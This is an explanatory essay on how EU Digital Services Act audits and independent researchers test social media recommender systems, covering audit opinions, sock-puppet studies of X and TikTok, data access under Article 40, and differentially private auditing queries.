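Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires every very large online platform and search engine to undergo an audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The company chooses and hires the auditor, and must give it all relevant data. The auditor checks whether the company has met each of its duties under the Act, along with any commitments it has made under the EU's voluntary codes. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) covers five services, including YouTube and Google Search, for which the accounting firm EY checked 352 duties in all.

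Auditors aim for "reasonable assurance", which means gathering enough evidence to think it unlikely that they have missed a serious fault. EY treated a fault at Google as serious if a safeguard failed for more than 5% of the year, if more than 5% of cases went wrong, or if the fault mattered for some other reason. A safeguard could therefore fail for 18 days without a negative finding. If an auditor applied the same threshold to a million statements of reasons, 50,000 could be defective.

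For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Comments and negative opinions normally come with recommendations and a suggested timetable. A single negative opinion makes the overall opinion on the service negative. EY found that Google's five audited services had complied with 331 of the 352 duties, or 94%, but all five received a negative overall opinion. For Google Shopping, the lack of a summary for one policy on product ratings was enough. Google complains that this "binary standard" gives an inaccurate picture, and it is right about the overall opinion. According to Gjorgjiev (2026), 19 of the 23 services whose audits came out in late 2025 received a negative one, so readers can barely tell from it whether a service lacked a summary or had a broken appeals system.

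The company has a month to adopt an audit implementation report. The report must describe how the company will carry out each recommendation, or justify refusing and explain what it will do instead. Google reported that it had already fixed 18 of its 21 negative findings, 11 of them before the audit ended.

Under Article 42, the company must send both reports to the European Commission and its national regulator, and publish them within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information from the public version, and anything that could create security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. Google's follow-up report, for example, omits most of the general information about the audit because, according to a note, it contained personal data. The regulators get the full text and the company's reasons for each removal.

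### How auditors tested the choice of feed

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which came out in late 2024. All four platforms had the same duty to let users choose how the system ranks their feeds, but the auditors checked compliance in different ways.

| Service and auditor | What the auditor reported | What a reader still can't tell |
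|---|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Changing the options changed what the system recommended | How much it changed, for how many accounts and for how long |
| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | Users could easily reach the options and change them at any time | Whether the apps kept the choice, and how far the feed changed |
| TikTok (KPMG) | There wasn't enough evidence that the options had worked properly for the whole period | Whether they had worked for most of it |

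EY's sentence about YouTube would be true even if only one recommended video in fifty changed. EY also made a check that outsiders can't. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that EY inspected the system's documentation and code and found that the main parameters matched those YouTube had published. Musk promised the same sort of confirmation for X's public code.

TikTok kept changing its recommender systems, and its auditor, KPMG, couldn't get enough evidence to assess all the changes. Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok did worse where KPMG admitted such limits, while YouTube and Meta received positive opinions on tests with similar weaknesses. Someone who compared only the opinions might conclude that TikTok's controls were the worst, when KPMG may just have been more candid than the other auditors.

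EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions, although people use the two apps differently. Both described the feed options as "directly and easily accessible". The Amsterdam District Court later ruled this design unlawful, partly because the apps didn't save a user's choice. Holznagel notes that campaigners had already pointed out the problem, but EY didn't mention it. An auditor could have found it by selecting the non-profiled feed, then closing and reopening the app.

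The audits do detect when an option is missing altogether. Meta (2024) reported that its first audits found that, for a period, Facebook Dating users couldn't turn off recommendations based on their activity. Meta added the option in February 2024.

### Who decides what the law means?

An auditor has to decide what "easy" means before checking whether a control is easy to reach. EY agreed with Meta that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Apple (2025) likewise lists interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks among its responsibilities in the audit of its App Store.

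These definitions are useful to outsiders once they are public. Facebook, for example, takes "timely" handling of a complaint to mean within 72 hours. But an auditor who accepts the company's definition checks only whether the company follows its own reading of the law. Auditors are reasonably wary of interpreting the law themselves, since accountants are not judges and two firms could read the same article differently. Holznagel thinks such disagreements would help the law develop. They would at least show regulators where companies have chosen a convenient definition. FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, used readability tests to judge whether X's terms were in plain language, and published its benchmark.

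EY, KPMG and Deloitte also stated in first-round reports that they gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems." EY explained that algorithms may not work as intended and may contain the biases of the people who program them. Holznagel replies that this is a reason to test them. The disclaimer's one merit is that it stops readers from taking a positive opinion on Article 27 as proof that a feed is unbiased. But many people would expect an audit of a recommender system to show whether its feed is biased.

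The largest gaps in the audits concern duties that the Commission is already investigating. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the duties to publish clear rules, give reasons and handle complaints, and the ban on manipulative design. EY argued that the Commission might hold important evidence that EY had not seen. An industry group that includes EY, KPMG and Deloitte recommends this approach. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

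Article 37 requires an auditor that cannot reach an opinion to explain why. The dispute is over whether an open investigation is a good enough reason. Even if it is, the auditor could publish its test results and withhold only the conclusion. For example, a finding that 140 of 1,000 sampled notices included no reason would still be useful, whatever evidence the Commission had.

### What changed in the later audits

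KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the 23 reports published in late 2025 with those from the year before. KPMG has an interest in the subject because it carries out some of these audits.

| Opinions on individual duties | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
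| Negative, parts of Articles 27 and 38 (ranking) | 13% to 25% | 0% |
| Negative, Article 17(1) (statements of reasons) | 26% | 5% |

The auditors found that many platforms still gave too little detail about how they weight their ranking parameters. No platform's internal controls were good enough to rely on alone, so the auditors also had to test results directly.

Some of the improvement is surely real, as Google's repairs suggest. But the overall percentages add up to 100 without the opinions that auditors withheld, which can make platforms look better than they are. If an auditor would give 10 negative opinions on 100 duties but withholds five of them because of investigations, the negative share falls from 10% to about 5%, even though the platform has changed nothing.

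A change of auditor can have the same effect. In the first round, FTI gave X negative opinions on duties that the Commission was investigating. It found gaps in how X had assessed the risks of its recommender systems. It also criticised X for treating its policy of limiting the reach of borderline posts only as a safeguard, without considering the risks of leaving those posts up. X did not accept FTI's recommendations because, it argued, the law was unclear and the Commission might disagree with FTI. X then hired BDO, which withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. KPMG found no negative opinion on any single duty in BDO's report, although the overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations. EY cited the same reason for giving no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram.

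Comparisons between services are also risky. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in 2024 but the largest share of any service in 2025. Its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the Act, and KPMG counted that opinion once for every duty within the article, so one fault could count several times.

The 2026 reports were still coming out at the start of December. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that child safety dominated those available, and that most companies now compare their safeguards with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. Those guidelines give auditors a standard that the companies didn't write. Similar guidance on how precisely a platform must explain its ranking weights would also help auditors. According to KPMG, the disinformation code, which includes commitments on ranking, also widens what auditors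 have to check.

Scott and Jahangir have built a searchable library of the reports that links each result to a page in the original. It makes hundreds of pages of repetitive text easier to use, but it can't include test results the auditors left out. Newly designated services will take some time to appear in it. The first services, designated in April 2023, published their audits about 19 months later. On the same schedule, ChatGPT's first audit would come out in spring 2028.

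### Checking what users are shown

Solarova and colleagues propose adding behavioural audits, which they call algorithmic audits. A tester creates accounts, gives them chosen interests and habits, and records what the platform shows them, rather than checking whether a control exists. Solarova and colleagues cite a test in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. A compliance auditor who checked only that TikTok offered explanations would have missed that these were false.

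| | Compliance audit | Behavioural audit |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Documents, code, interviews and samples of records | What the platform shows to test accounts |
| Period | Often a check at one moment | Days or weeks of use |
| Access | Internal systems | The app that everyone uses |
| A fault it can find | Demotions for which the platform sent no notice | A "non-profiled" feed that still follows a user's viewing history |
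| A fault it can miss | A control that exists but does very little | A demotion that looks like a lack of interest |

Solarova and colleagues describe a test of the DSA's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling, but they did not run it. Two groups of accounts, one aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25, would have the same interests and use the app for up to an hour a day over 20 days. If the minors' accounts did not receive significantly fewer advertisements matching their interests than the adults' accounts, the testers would conclude that the platform was profiling the minors.

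Comparing minors' accounts with adults' could make a platform that obeyed the law appear to break it, because with only a few accounts in each group, a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance. A platform that profiled minors slightly less than adults could also pass, although the law bans the practice when the platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor. Comparing minors' accounts with one another would be a better test. If accounts interested in gaming saw far more gaming advertisements than accounts interested in beauty, the platform would probably be profiling them, provided the testers had ruled out advertisements matched only to the video on screen.

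Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural audits also have broader weaknesses. Testers must build separate software for each platform, simulated users don't behave much like real people, and other researchers often can't reproduce the results. Such audits also can't check a company's complaints system or internal records. Outside researchers already run such tests, but a DSA auditor could combine them with the platform's logs. If a post fell in a test account's feed, the logs would show whether the platform had demoted it.

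### What a useful finding would state

Whichever method auditors use, readers need enough detail to judge the result and to check later whether the platform has fixed the fault. The finding below is invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System and version | A short-video app's near-nudity classifier, versions 41 to 43 |
| Dates | Demotions from 1 to 31 March 2027 |
| Question | How often did the platform demote posts that its rule doesn't cover? |
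| Method | Two reviewers judged each post separately, and a third settled disagreements. The auditor mixed in posts that the platform had not demoted, so reviewers couldn't tell which were which. |
| Sample | 1,200 demoted posts, chosen at random from 3 million |
| Result | 96 mistakes, or 8% (95% confidence interval: 6.5% to 9.5%) |
| Platform's reply | It accepts 70 of the mistakes and says that the other 26 posts broke the rule. |
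| Repair | The platform must correct the classifier and recheck the March demotions by 30 September 2027. The auditor will test a new sample in October. |

From this, a reader can work out that the platform wrongly demoted roughly 195,000 to 285,000 posts in March. The platform's published reply also shows how much of the finding is in dispute. Even if the platform is right about all 26 disputed posts, the best estimate is still 175,000 wrongful demotions.

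Anyone who gets a different result in June can use the version numbers to check whether the classifier has changed since. Platforms would need to keep a log of changes and copies of old versions, which might also have helped KPMG in its audit of TikTok. The confidence interval helps readers interpret the October test. If the error rate in a new sample of 1,200 is 4%, the classifier has almost certainly improved, but at 7% the difference could easily be chance.

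An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 60 of the 1,200 posts were in Maltese and 12 of those were demoted by mistake. The estimated error rate for Maltese would be 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. The auditor should report this as a reason to draw a larger Maltese sample, since 60 posts are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

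### Who chooses the auditor and edits the report?

Under Article 37, an auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and must promise not to do so in the following one. Its fee may not depend on the audit's result, and it may not audit the same company under the Act for more than ten years in a row. Google's *DSA Audit Report* (2025) on Google Play includes an appendix of documents attesting that the auditor meets such independence requirements.

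Under these rules, auditors can still hope to be hired again. Albert sees X's switch to BDO as a sign that a company can replace a critical auditor with a more deferential one. The timing supports this, but companies also change auditors for ordinary reasons such as cost, and AliExpress changed its auditor in the same year. A critical auditor doesn't always lose the client. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors in both 2025 and 2026, and rejected the company's argument that site-wide age checks would push people towards less safe sites.

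A regulator could appoint each auditor for about four years, at the company's expense, and allow dismissal only with its consent. The auditor could then learn the recommender system without depending on the company for its next contract. Making companies change auditors more often would be a poor solution, because a new firm needs time to understand a large system and the company would still choose the replacement. Appointing auditors would take the regulator some effort, and it would need to watch for auditors who exaggerate faults to please it.

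The company also controls the public version of the audit report. Solarova and colleagues could read only the public reports, and they note that the confidential annexes may describe the technical procedures in more detail. A reader therefore can't tell whether an auditor ran a weak test or the company removed the description of a strong one.

Companies have good reasons to keep some details private, such as spam thresholds and the design of a ranking model. Those reasons hardly apply to the number of posts an auditor sampled, the error rate or the deadline for fixing problems. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal made a similar distinction in Mekić's case, where it found that a general fear of evasion wasn't enough to justify secrecy. The Commission already receives the full reports and the reasons for each redaction, so it could apply the same test and tell companies to restore details they had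 no specific reason to hide.

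## How can the same test be run on several platforms?

The DSA's yearly audits can't show whether TikTok treats political posts more evenly than X does, because each auditor examines one company and often uses that company's own definitions. Researchers who want to compare platforms have to design their own test and run it on each one, usually without the companies' help. They get their evidence in four main ways.

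| Method | What researchers do | What it can show | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sock-puppet accounts | Run accounts with chosen traits and record what the platform recommends to them | How a feed changes when one trait changes | Scripted accounts don't behave like people |
| Data donation | Ask users for copies of what a platform showed them or holds about them | What real people saw | Volunteers differ from other users |
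| Browser extensions | Record or reorder people's feeds as the page loads | What people saw, and how a different order affects them | Extensions miss phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling |
| Platform data | Ask the company for posts, view counts or logs | Patterns across millions of posts | The company decides what the data include |

Researchers can create two sock puppet accounts that differ only in, say, the news outlets they follow, which they couldn't do with real people. But the difference has to be large enough to affect the recommendations. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes a pilot in which accounts passively watched many partisan election videos, yet TikTok didn't personalise their feeds politically to any meaningful extent. Without the pilot, the researchers might have concluded that TikTok treats left-leaning and right-leaning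 users alike. They also had to collect recommendations without playing the videos, because playing one can change what TikTok recommends next.

The choice between real and artificial users can change even a basic measurement, such as the share of posts in a feed that come from accounts the user doesn't follow. A crowdsourced audit from 2023 found that this share was 37% in the ranked feed of Twitter (now X). In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) found 56% to 62% among sock puppets that followed political accounts in late 2024, and write that the share has increased. X may well have changed its feed, but each of these sock puppets followed only about a dozen accounts. Someone who follows hundreds gives X many more posts from followed accounts to choose from.

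A browser extension can reorder a feed after the platform sends it and before the user sees it. The one in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), by Piccardi and colleagues, intercepts new posts from X, sends them to the researchers' server for scoring and reordering, and then lets the page load in the new order. The scoring can use a simple keyword search or a language model, according to *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to such experiments. If researchers randomly choose who gets which order, they can measure its effect on people without X's cooperation.

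### The amplification ratio

Many of these tests report an amplification ratio, which is exposure to some content in the ranked feed divided by exposure to it in a baseline feed. Suppose political posts make up 12% of impressions in people's ranked feeds and 8% in a chronological feed of the accounts they follow, where an impression is one showing of one post to one person. The ratio is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5, so ranking has raised the political share by half. A ratio of 1 would mean no change, and 0.5 would mean ranking had halved the share.

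Researchers also have to state whether they are comparing shares or counts. If people see 300 posts a day in the ranked feed, 36 of them political, and 100 in the chronological feed, 8 of them political, the ratio between the feeds is 4.5 by count but 1.5 by share (12% versus 8%).

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen group of users on the chronological one. This gave its own researchers an unusually good baseline for a study the company released in 2021. Huszár and colleagues compared the two groups and found that ranking amplified the mainstream political right more than the left in six of the seven countries they studied. The study is now mainly of historical interest because X has since replaced the ranking system.

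Not every platform has a comparable baseline. TikTok fills its For You feed almost entirely with recommendations, most of which would never appear in a chronological list of posts from accounts the person follows. Researchers could use the country's most popular videos as a baseline instead, but then the ratio measures something else. In this invented example, both platforms show people the same share of political posts:

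| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Political share of the ranked feed | 12% | 12% |
| Political share of the baseline | 8% (chronological feed) | 15% (most popular videos) |
| Amplification ratio | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The baselines account for the whole difference between Platform A, which seems to promote politics, and Platform B, which seems to suppress it. Researchers should therefore publish the shares along with the ratios, and compare ratios only between platforms with the same kind of baseline.

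### X during the 2024 US election

About half of the posts in X's For You feed come from accounts that the reader doesn't follow, so those posts have no chronological baseline either. Ye and colleagues, whose audit appeared at FAccT 2025, a conference on fairness in computing, used other sock puppets as the baseline. They ran 120 accounts in four groups of thirty from early October to 19 November 2024. One group followed left-leaning news outlets and leading Democrats, one followed right-leaning outlets and leading Republicans, one followed a balanced mix, and one followed nobody. None of the accounts clicked on, liked or replied to anything. A program copied their feeds four times a day and collected 9.79 million posts.

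For each account that X recommended, the researchers divided its exposure in the partisan feeds by its exposure in the balanced feeds, giving more weight to posts near the top. They added 1 to both numbers, which prevents division by zero but also moves the ratio closer to 1 for accounts that rarely appear. An account that appears twice per 1,000 posts in left-leaning feeds and once per 1,000 in balanced feeds gets (2 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 1.5 instead of 2.

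X showed partisan sock puppets more content from their own side. Among the 50 accounts that X recommended most to each group, Ye and colleagues found that those amplified to left-leaning sock puppets got 37% more exposure on average than in the balanced feeds. The figure for right-leaning sock puppets was 30%. X showed sock puppets that followed nobody more content from right-leaning accounts than from left-leaning ones. Among the 20 accounts it recommended most to them, right-leaning accounts got 30% of the exposure and left-leaning ones got 13%. The gap was smaller among the top 100, where the shares were 31% and 21%.

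The 37% and 30% come from comparing one ranked feed with another, so they can't measure an effect that ranking has on all users. If X doubled a commentator's exposure for everyone, from 10 to 20 posts per 1,000 in right-leaning feeds and from 5 to 10 in balanced ones, a simple ratio between the two feeds would stay at 2. Musk was among the 50 accounts that X recommended most to left-leaning sock puppets, but he still counts as "de-amplified" there because the balanced feeds contained even more of his posts.

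The result for sock puppets that followed nobody has no baseline, so the audit can't distinguish a biased procedure from an even-handed one applied to unequal material. X may have favoured right-leaning accounts, or those accounts may have posted more and attracted more replies during the campaign.

### TikTok during the same election

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. Each week from late April to early November 2024, they set up 21 new accounts on phones with faked locations in New York, Texas and Georgia. They used most accounts to watch up to 400 videos aligned with one party, then to watch whatever TikTok recommended for six days. The researchers matched the Democratic and Republican channels by followers and likes. They also paired accounts from opposite sides and compared the same number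 of recommendations for each.

In an audit of TikTok, Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the other side. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the researchers' own account of the project, reports that Democratic accounts saw attacks on their own party 14.2% of the time, compared with 5.8% for Republican accounts.

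They built 48 statistical models using likes, comments, shares and follower counts to test whether popularity could explain this. In every model, the skew was substantially larger than popularity predicted. That weakens the most obvious innocent explanation, but others remain. The Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders, and TikTok may simply favour the way creators make videos. The researchers don't claim to know whether TikTok designed the skew or it emerged from how the system responds to users.

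The study also lost a lot of data: only 323 of the 567 attempted runs were usable. An earlier version, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), reports that just 23% of the unique videos recommended had English transcripts, which the researchers needed to classify them. They checked a large sample of the other videos and found no significant difference in the partisan mix. They registered their plan before analysing the data, but only shortly before they stopped collecting it.

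The audits of X and TikTok both found more right-leaning content, but they don't show which platform is more skewed. On X, the researchers gave accounts a political leaning by having them follow people, then classified whoever wrote the recommended posts. On TikTok, they had the accounts watch videos, then classified the recommended videos. Left-leaning accounts saw the stronger amplification of their own side on X, while Republican accounts did on TikTok. Either the platforms or the methods could explain that difference.

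Comparing platforms using the figures in *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) would be even more misleading. The feed of one sock puppet account on TikTok was about 9.7% political, and that of another on Instagram was about 41% political. But the TikTok account followed German political accounts around the 2025 federal election, while the Instagram account followed American ones around the 2024 presidential election. The fourfold gap could come from the country, the election or the choice of accounts to follow, rather than from the platform.

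### How to make a comparison sound

A sound comparison keeps everything the same except the platform. Suppose researchers want to know how much politics TikTok, Instagram and YouTube recommend to 20-year-olds who watch some news. They could start 20 accounts on each app in the same week, with the same ages, towns and type of phone. Each account would watch the same 100 news clips to the end, which is possible because creators often post one clip on several apps. Two people would then classify every recommended clip without knowing which app it came from.

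The same behaviour can affect two systems differently. If one app responds mainly to what people watch and another to whom they follow, watching 100 news clips will greatly increase the news recommended on the first and hardly change the second. The researchers could therefore also run a version in which each account keeps watching news until 20% of its recommendations are news. Using a fixed number of clips lets them compare how strongly each app reacts to the same actions, while using a fixed target lets them compare what the apps recommend once they have picked up the interest.

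The number of accounts matters more than the number of clips. If researchers collect 500 clips from each of the 20 accounts, they have 10,000 clips per app, but clips in the same feed tend to be similar. Suppose the average political share is 12% and accounts typically differ from that average by 5 percentage points. The standard error, a measure of how far chance could move the average, is then about 1.1 points. Treating all 10,000 clips as independent would put it at 0.3 points and make small differences between apps look real.

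The researchers should also repeat the whole test in other months. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites findings that TikTok audit results soon go out of date. Solarova and colleagues note that small choices, such as session length, can change an audit's conclusion. This is a good reason to publish the main measure, the number of accounts and the rules for discarding failed runs before the test starts. Otherwise researchers could try several session lengths and report only the most striking result.

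### The same coding on six platforms

The broadest recent comparison, Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), used the same definitions on every platform but couldn't collect posts in the same way. In October 2025, Science Feedback and its partners gathered about 3.3 million posts from France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain on health, climate change, migration, the war in Ukraine and national politics. They sampled about 500 posts per platform in each country, giving a post with a million views 100 times the chance of one with 10,000, so that the sample reflected what people saw. Professional fact-checkers then judged whether each post was false or misleading.

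| Platform | Main source of the posts | False or misleading (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Official research access and simulated searches | 25.0% (22.6–27.5%) |
| Facebook | Meta's research library, with limits on smaller accounts | 14.9% (13.2–16.8%) |
| YouTube | Official research access, simulated searches and recommendations | 12.3% (10.6–13.9%) |
| X | A commercial scraping tool | 10.6% (9.0–12.2%) |
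| Instagram | Meta's research library, with limits on smaller accounts | 7.7% (6.5–9.2%) |
| LinkedIn | A random sample from the company | 1.0% (0.5–1.5%) |

The figures cover only subjects that attract misinformation, and half of the roughly 100 search terms in each language were either ambiguous or typical of misleading claims, so it doesn't follow that a quarter of everything on TikTok is false. The figures also lack a baseline, as the 12% in the worked example would without the 8%. TikTok may rank false posts highly, or its users may upload more of them.

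In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) tested how much the search terms affected results from the project's first round, in spring 2025. They recalculated the results hundreds of times with randomly resampled lists of terms. TikTok's interval widened from 17.9–22.6% to 12.6–25.5%, and X's from 7.3–10.4% to 5.9–14.0%. TikTok probably still had the larger share, but the two intervals now overlap. Facebook's interval barely changed, but only because the researchers had no record of which terms had led to its posts. Averages across countries also obscure large differences: the share on TikTok was 43% in French and 8% in Polish.

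Comparisons over time need similar caution. Science Feedback reports that YouTube's share rose from about 8.5% in the first round to about 12%. But between the rounds, Science Feedback gained official research access to YouTube and added the videos it found that way, which may account for part of the rise.

The platforms rank very differently on another of its measures. The "misinformation premium" compares how many interactions low-credibility and high-credibility accounts get per post and follower. It was about 11 on YouTube and 10 on X but only 2 on TikTok, according to Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*. Science Feedback treats the premium as a sign of algorithmic amplification. It may be, but low-credibility accounts had fewer followers on average, and a small, devoted audience might interact more per person under any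 ranking.

### The same change in three feeds

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly gave each person either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and a second also ranked insults and outrage lower. A third added news from 95 credible outlets. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that challenged party stereotypes, and the fifth replaced them with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

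On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Testing on Facebook alone or X alone would have suggested opposite conclusions about how this kind of ranking affects the time people spend on a platform.

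The extension changed all three feeds at once, so nobody can tell which platform produced the change in political feeling. Political feeling was also one of ten outcomes the researchers had planned in advance to test. Even if the extension had affected none of them, there would be up to a 40% chance of at least one passing the usual statistical threshold. But Piccardi's ten-day experiment on X had already found a similar drop of 2.1 points, which makes a chance result less likely.

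Self-selection is harder to deal with. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the study includes only those who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. About 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. People left the different groups at similar rates, so dropouts shouldn't distort the comparison between feeds. But people willing to run a research extension for months may not react like other users. The extension also didn't change the feeds on people's phones, so the same ranking might have a larger effect if a platform adopted it everywhere.

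### Access to data under Article 40

Researchers have long depended on what platforms choose to share. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) studied Twitter before it became X, mainly because the company used to provide the necessary data and no longer does. Article 40 of the DSA requires very large online platforms and search engines to share some data with researchers. Under Article 40(12), researchers can ask a company directly for data that are publicly accessible in its service, such as posts and view counts. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a national regulator can also get non-public data. In both cases, they must be studying systemic risks in the EU, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure.

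Since 29 October 2025, the vetted route has followed a delegated act, in which the European Commission filled in the details of the law. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on the application and sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers can ask for records of what individual users saw, data behind recommendations, moderation records and the results of a platform's own experiments. With these records from two platforms, they could compare how many views posts lose after a demotion.

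So far, the law has worked poorly for Science Feedback. In December 2024, the organization asked all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 public posts per language, which would have made search terms unnecessary. Only LinkedIn supplied one. X refused in January 2025, arguing that the project didn't meet the Act's requirements on systemic risk, and by February 2026 it had not answered an appeal or a second application. Science Feedback also requested non-public data in January 2026 and had received no answers when it published its results.

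On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing research. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains that this was the first non-compliance decision under the Act and that X had broken three transparency duties, which concerned researchers' access to data, its paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements. According to IRIS Merlin, researchers could no longer collect X's public data independently, and X's own procedure for granting access was full of obstacles. The Commission gave X 90 working days to deal with the data-access breach. In October 2025, it had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data.

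It is less clear whether Article 40(12) protects sock puppets, since a personalised feed is visible only to the account that receives it. TikTok stepped up its detection of automated accounts after 11 November 2024, which ended Ibrahim and colleagues' audit before they could study the months after the election. Platforms have good reason to block fake accounts, because spammers use them too. Platforms could let researchers register test accounts, but they would then know which accounts were testing them and could treat those accounts differently.

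## Can platforms be tested without exposing users' data?

Sock-puppet accounts show how a feed responds to invented people. A platform could instead run its ranking system on thousands of real users and count what each group would see. To let outsiders run this test, it would have to protect its users' data, such as what they watched and what the system has inferred about them. It would also have to protect its model, which competitors could copy and spammers could study.

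A platform's ranking model is hard to separate from users' private data because the model learns from their records. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that Twitter's 2023 code release included neither the models nor the records. Even a single relevance score can reveal private information. If a post about disability benefits scores very high for one user, anyone who sees the score can guess that the user is disabled or cares for someone who is.

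### What an auditor needs instead

An auditor can answer many questions without seeing any individual user's score or the formula that produced it. To find out whether a job advertisement favours men, for example, the auditor only needs to know how the scores are distributed among men and among women.

A platform can sometimes be tested using only its finished feeds. Bluesky is a social network where anyone can run a feed that ranks posts from a shared pool. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compared 64,853 sets of posts with identical text across 250 of these feeds. In 33% of the sets, a feed showed one copy and left out another. Authors whose posts a feed had never shown before scored 0.061 lower on a scale where first place counts as 1, second as 1/2 and third as 1/3, which is roughly the difference between fifth place and seventh. None of 304 features of the posts explained the gap, though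 a feed's operator may have reasons to distrust an unknown account that repeats someone else's text.

This method depends on identical posts appearing by chance, and it can't show whether a feed treats groups of readers differently. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* concluded that the methods companies use internally are the best ways to study a recommender system's effects on its users.

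### How noise hides one person

Suppose an auditor asks how many of 100 volunteers get a high score for a post about debt advice, and the true answer is 41. If the auditor already knows that 40 of the other 99 got a high score, they can work out that the last volunteer, Ana, did too. If the platform adds a small random number and reports 39 or 43 instead, the auditor can't tell whether Ana got a high score.

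Differential privacy turns this idea into a guarantee. Let M be the procedure that produces the answer, and let D₁ and D₂ be two sets of data that differ by one person. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

The inequality must also hold with D₁ and D₂ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so any answer is at most 1.65 times as likely if Ana is among the high scorers as it is if she isn't. Someone who was 50% sure that she is a high scorer could be at most 62% sure after seeing the answer.

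One person can change a count by at most one, so the platform can meet the guarantee by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of 1/ε. At ε = 0.5, the noise averages 2 in size and exceeds 6 about 5% of the time. An error of 2 is more than three percentage points in a group of 60 people but hardly matters in a group of 6,000.

An auditor who could repeat the question 100 times and average the answers would cancel most of the noise. The platform therefore sets a privacy budget, a total ε that all the questions share. If ten questions share a budget of 1, each gets 0.1, and the average noise in each answer rises from 1 to 10.

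### A query for relevance scores

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2023), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, applied differential privacy to ranking. They propose that platforms give vetted auditors a private way to query the system that calculates relevance scores. For an engineering job advertisement, the test would work like this:

1. The auditor recruits men and women who are qualified for the job, then uploads the advertisement and a separate list for each group.
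2. The platform calculates a relevance score for each person. It holds constant anything that varies from visit to visit, such as the time of day.
3. The platform counts how many people in each group got each score, adds Laplace noise to every count and returns the noisy counts.
4. The auditor compares the groups.

The auditor never sees an individual score, the model or the code. The result might look like this invented example, with 2,000 people in each group:

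| Relevance score | Qualified men (noisy count) | Qualified women (noisy count) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 598 (30%) | 803 (40%) |
| Middle | 801 (40%) | 798 (40%) |
| High | 603 (30%) | 397 (20%) |

Imana and colleagues test for equality of opportunity, which means that each score should be about as common among qualified people in one group as in another. The gap between groups can be no larger than a set limit, α (alpha). Here the largest gap is 10 percentage points, so the system fails if α is 0.05 and passes if α is 0.2.

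They also calculated how many people an auditor needs. In these formulas, n is the number of qualified people in each group, |A| the number of groups, |Y| the number of possible scores and δ the permitted chance of error:

- Without privacy: n ≥ (2/α²) × ln(2|A||Y|/δ)
- With privacy: n ≥ (8/α²) × ln(3|A||Y|/δ)

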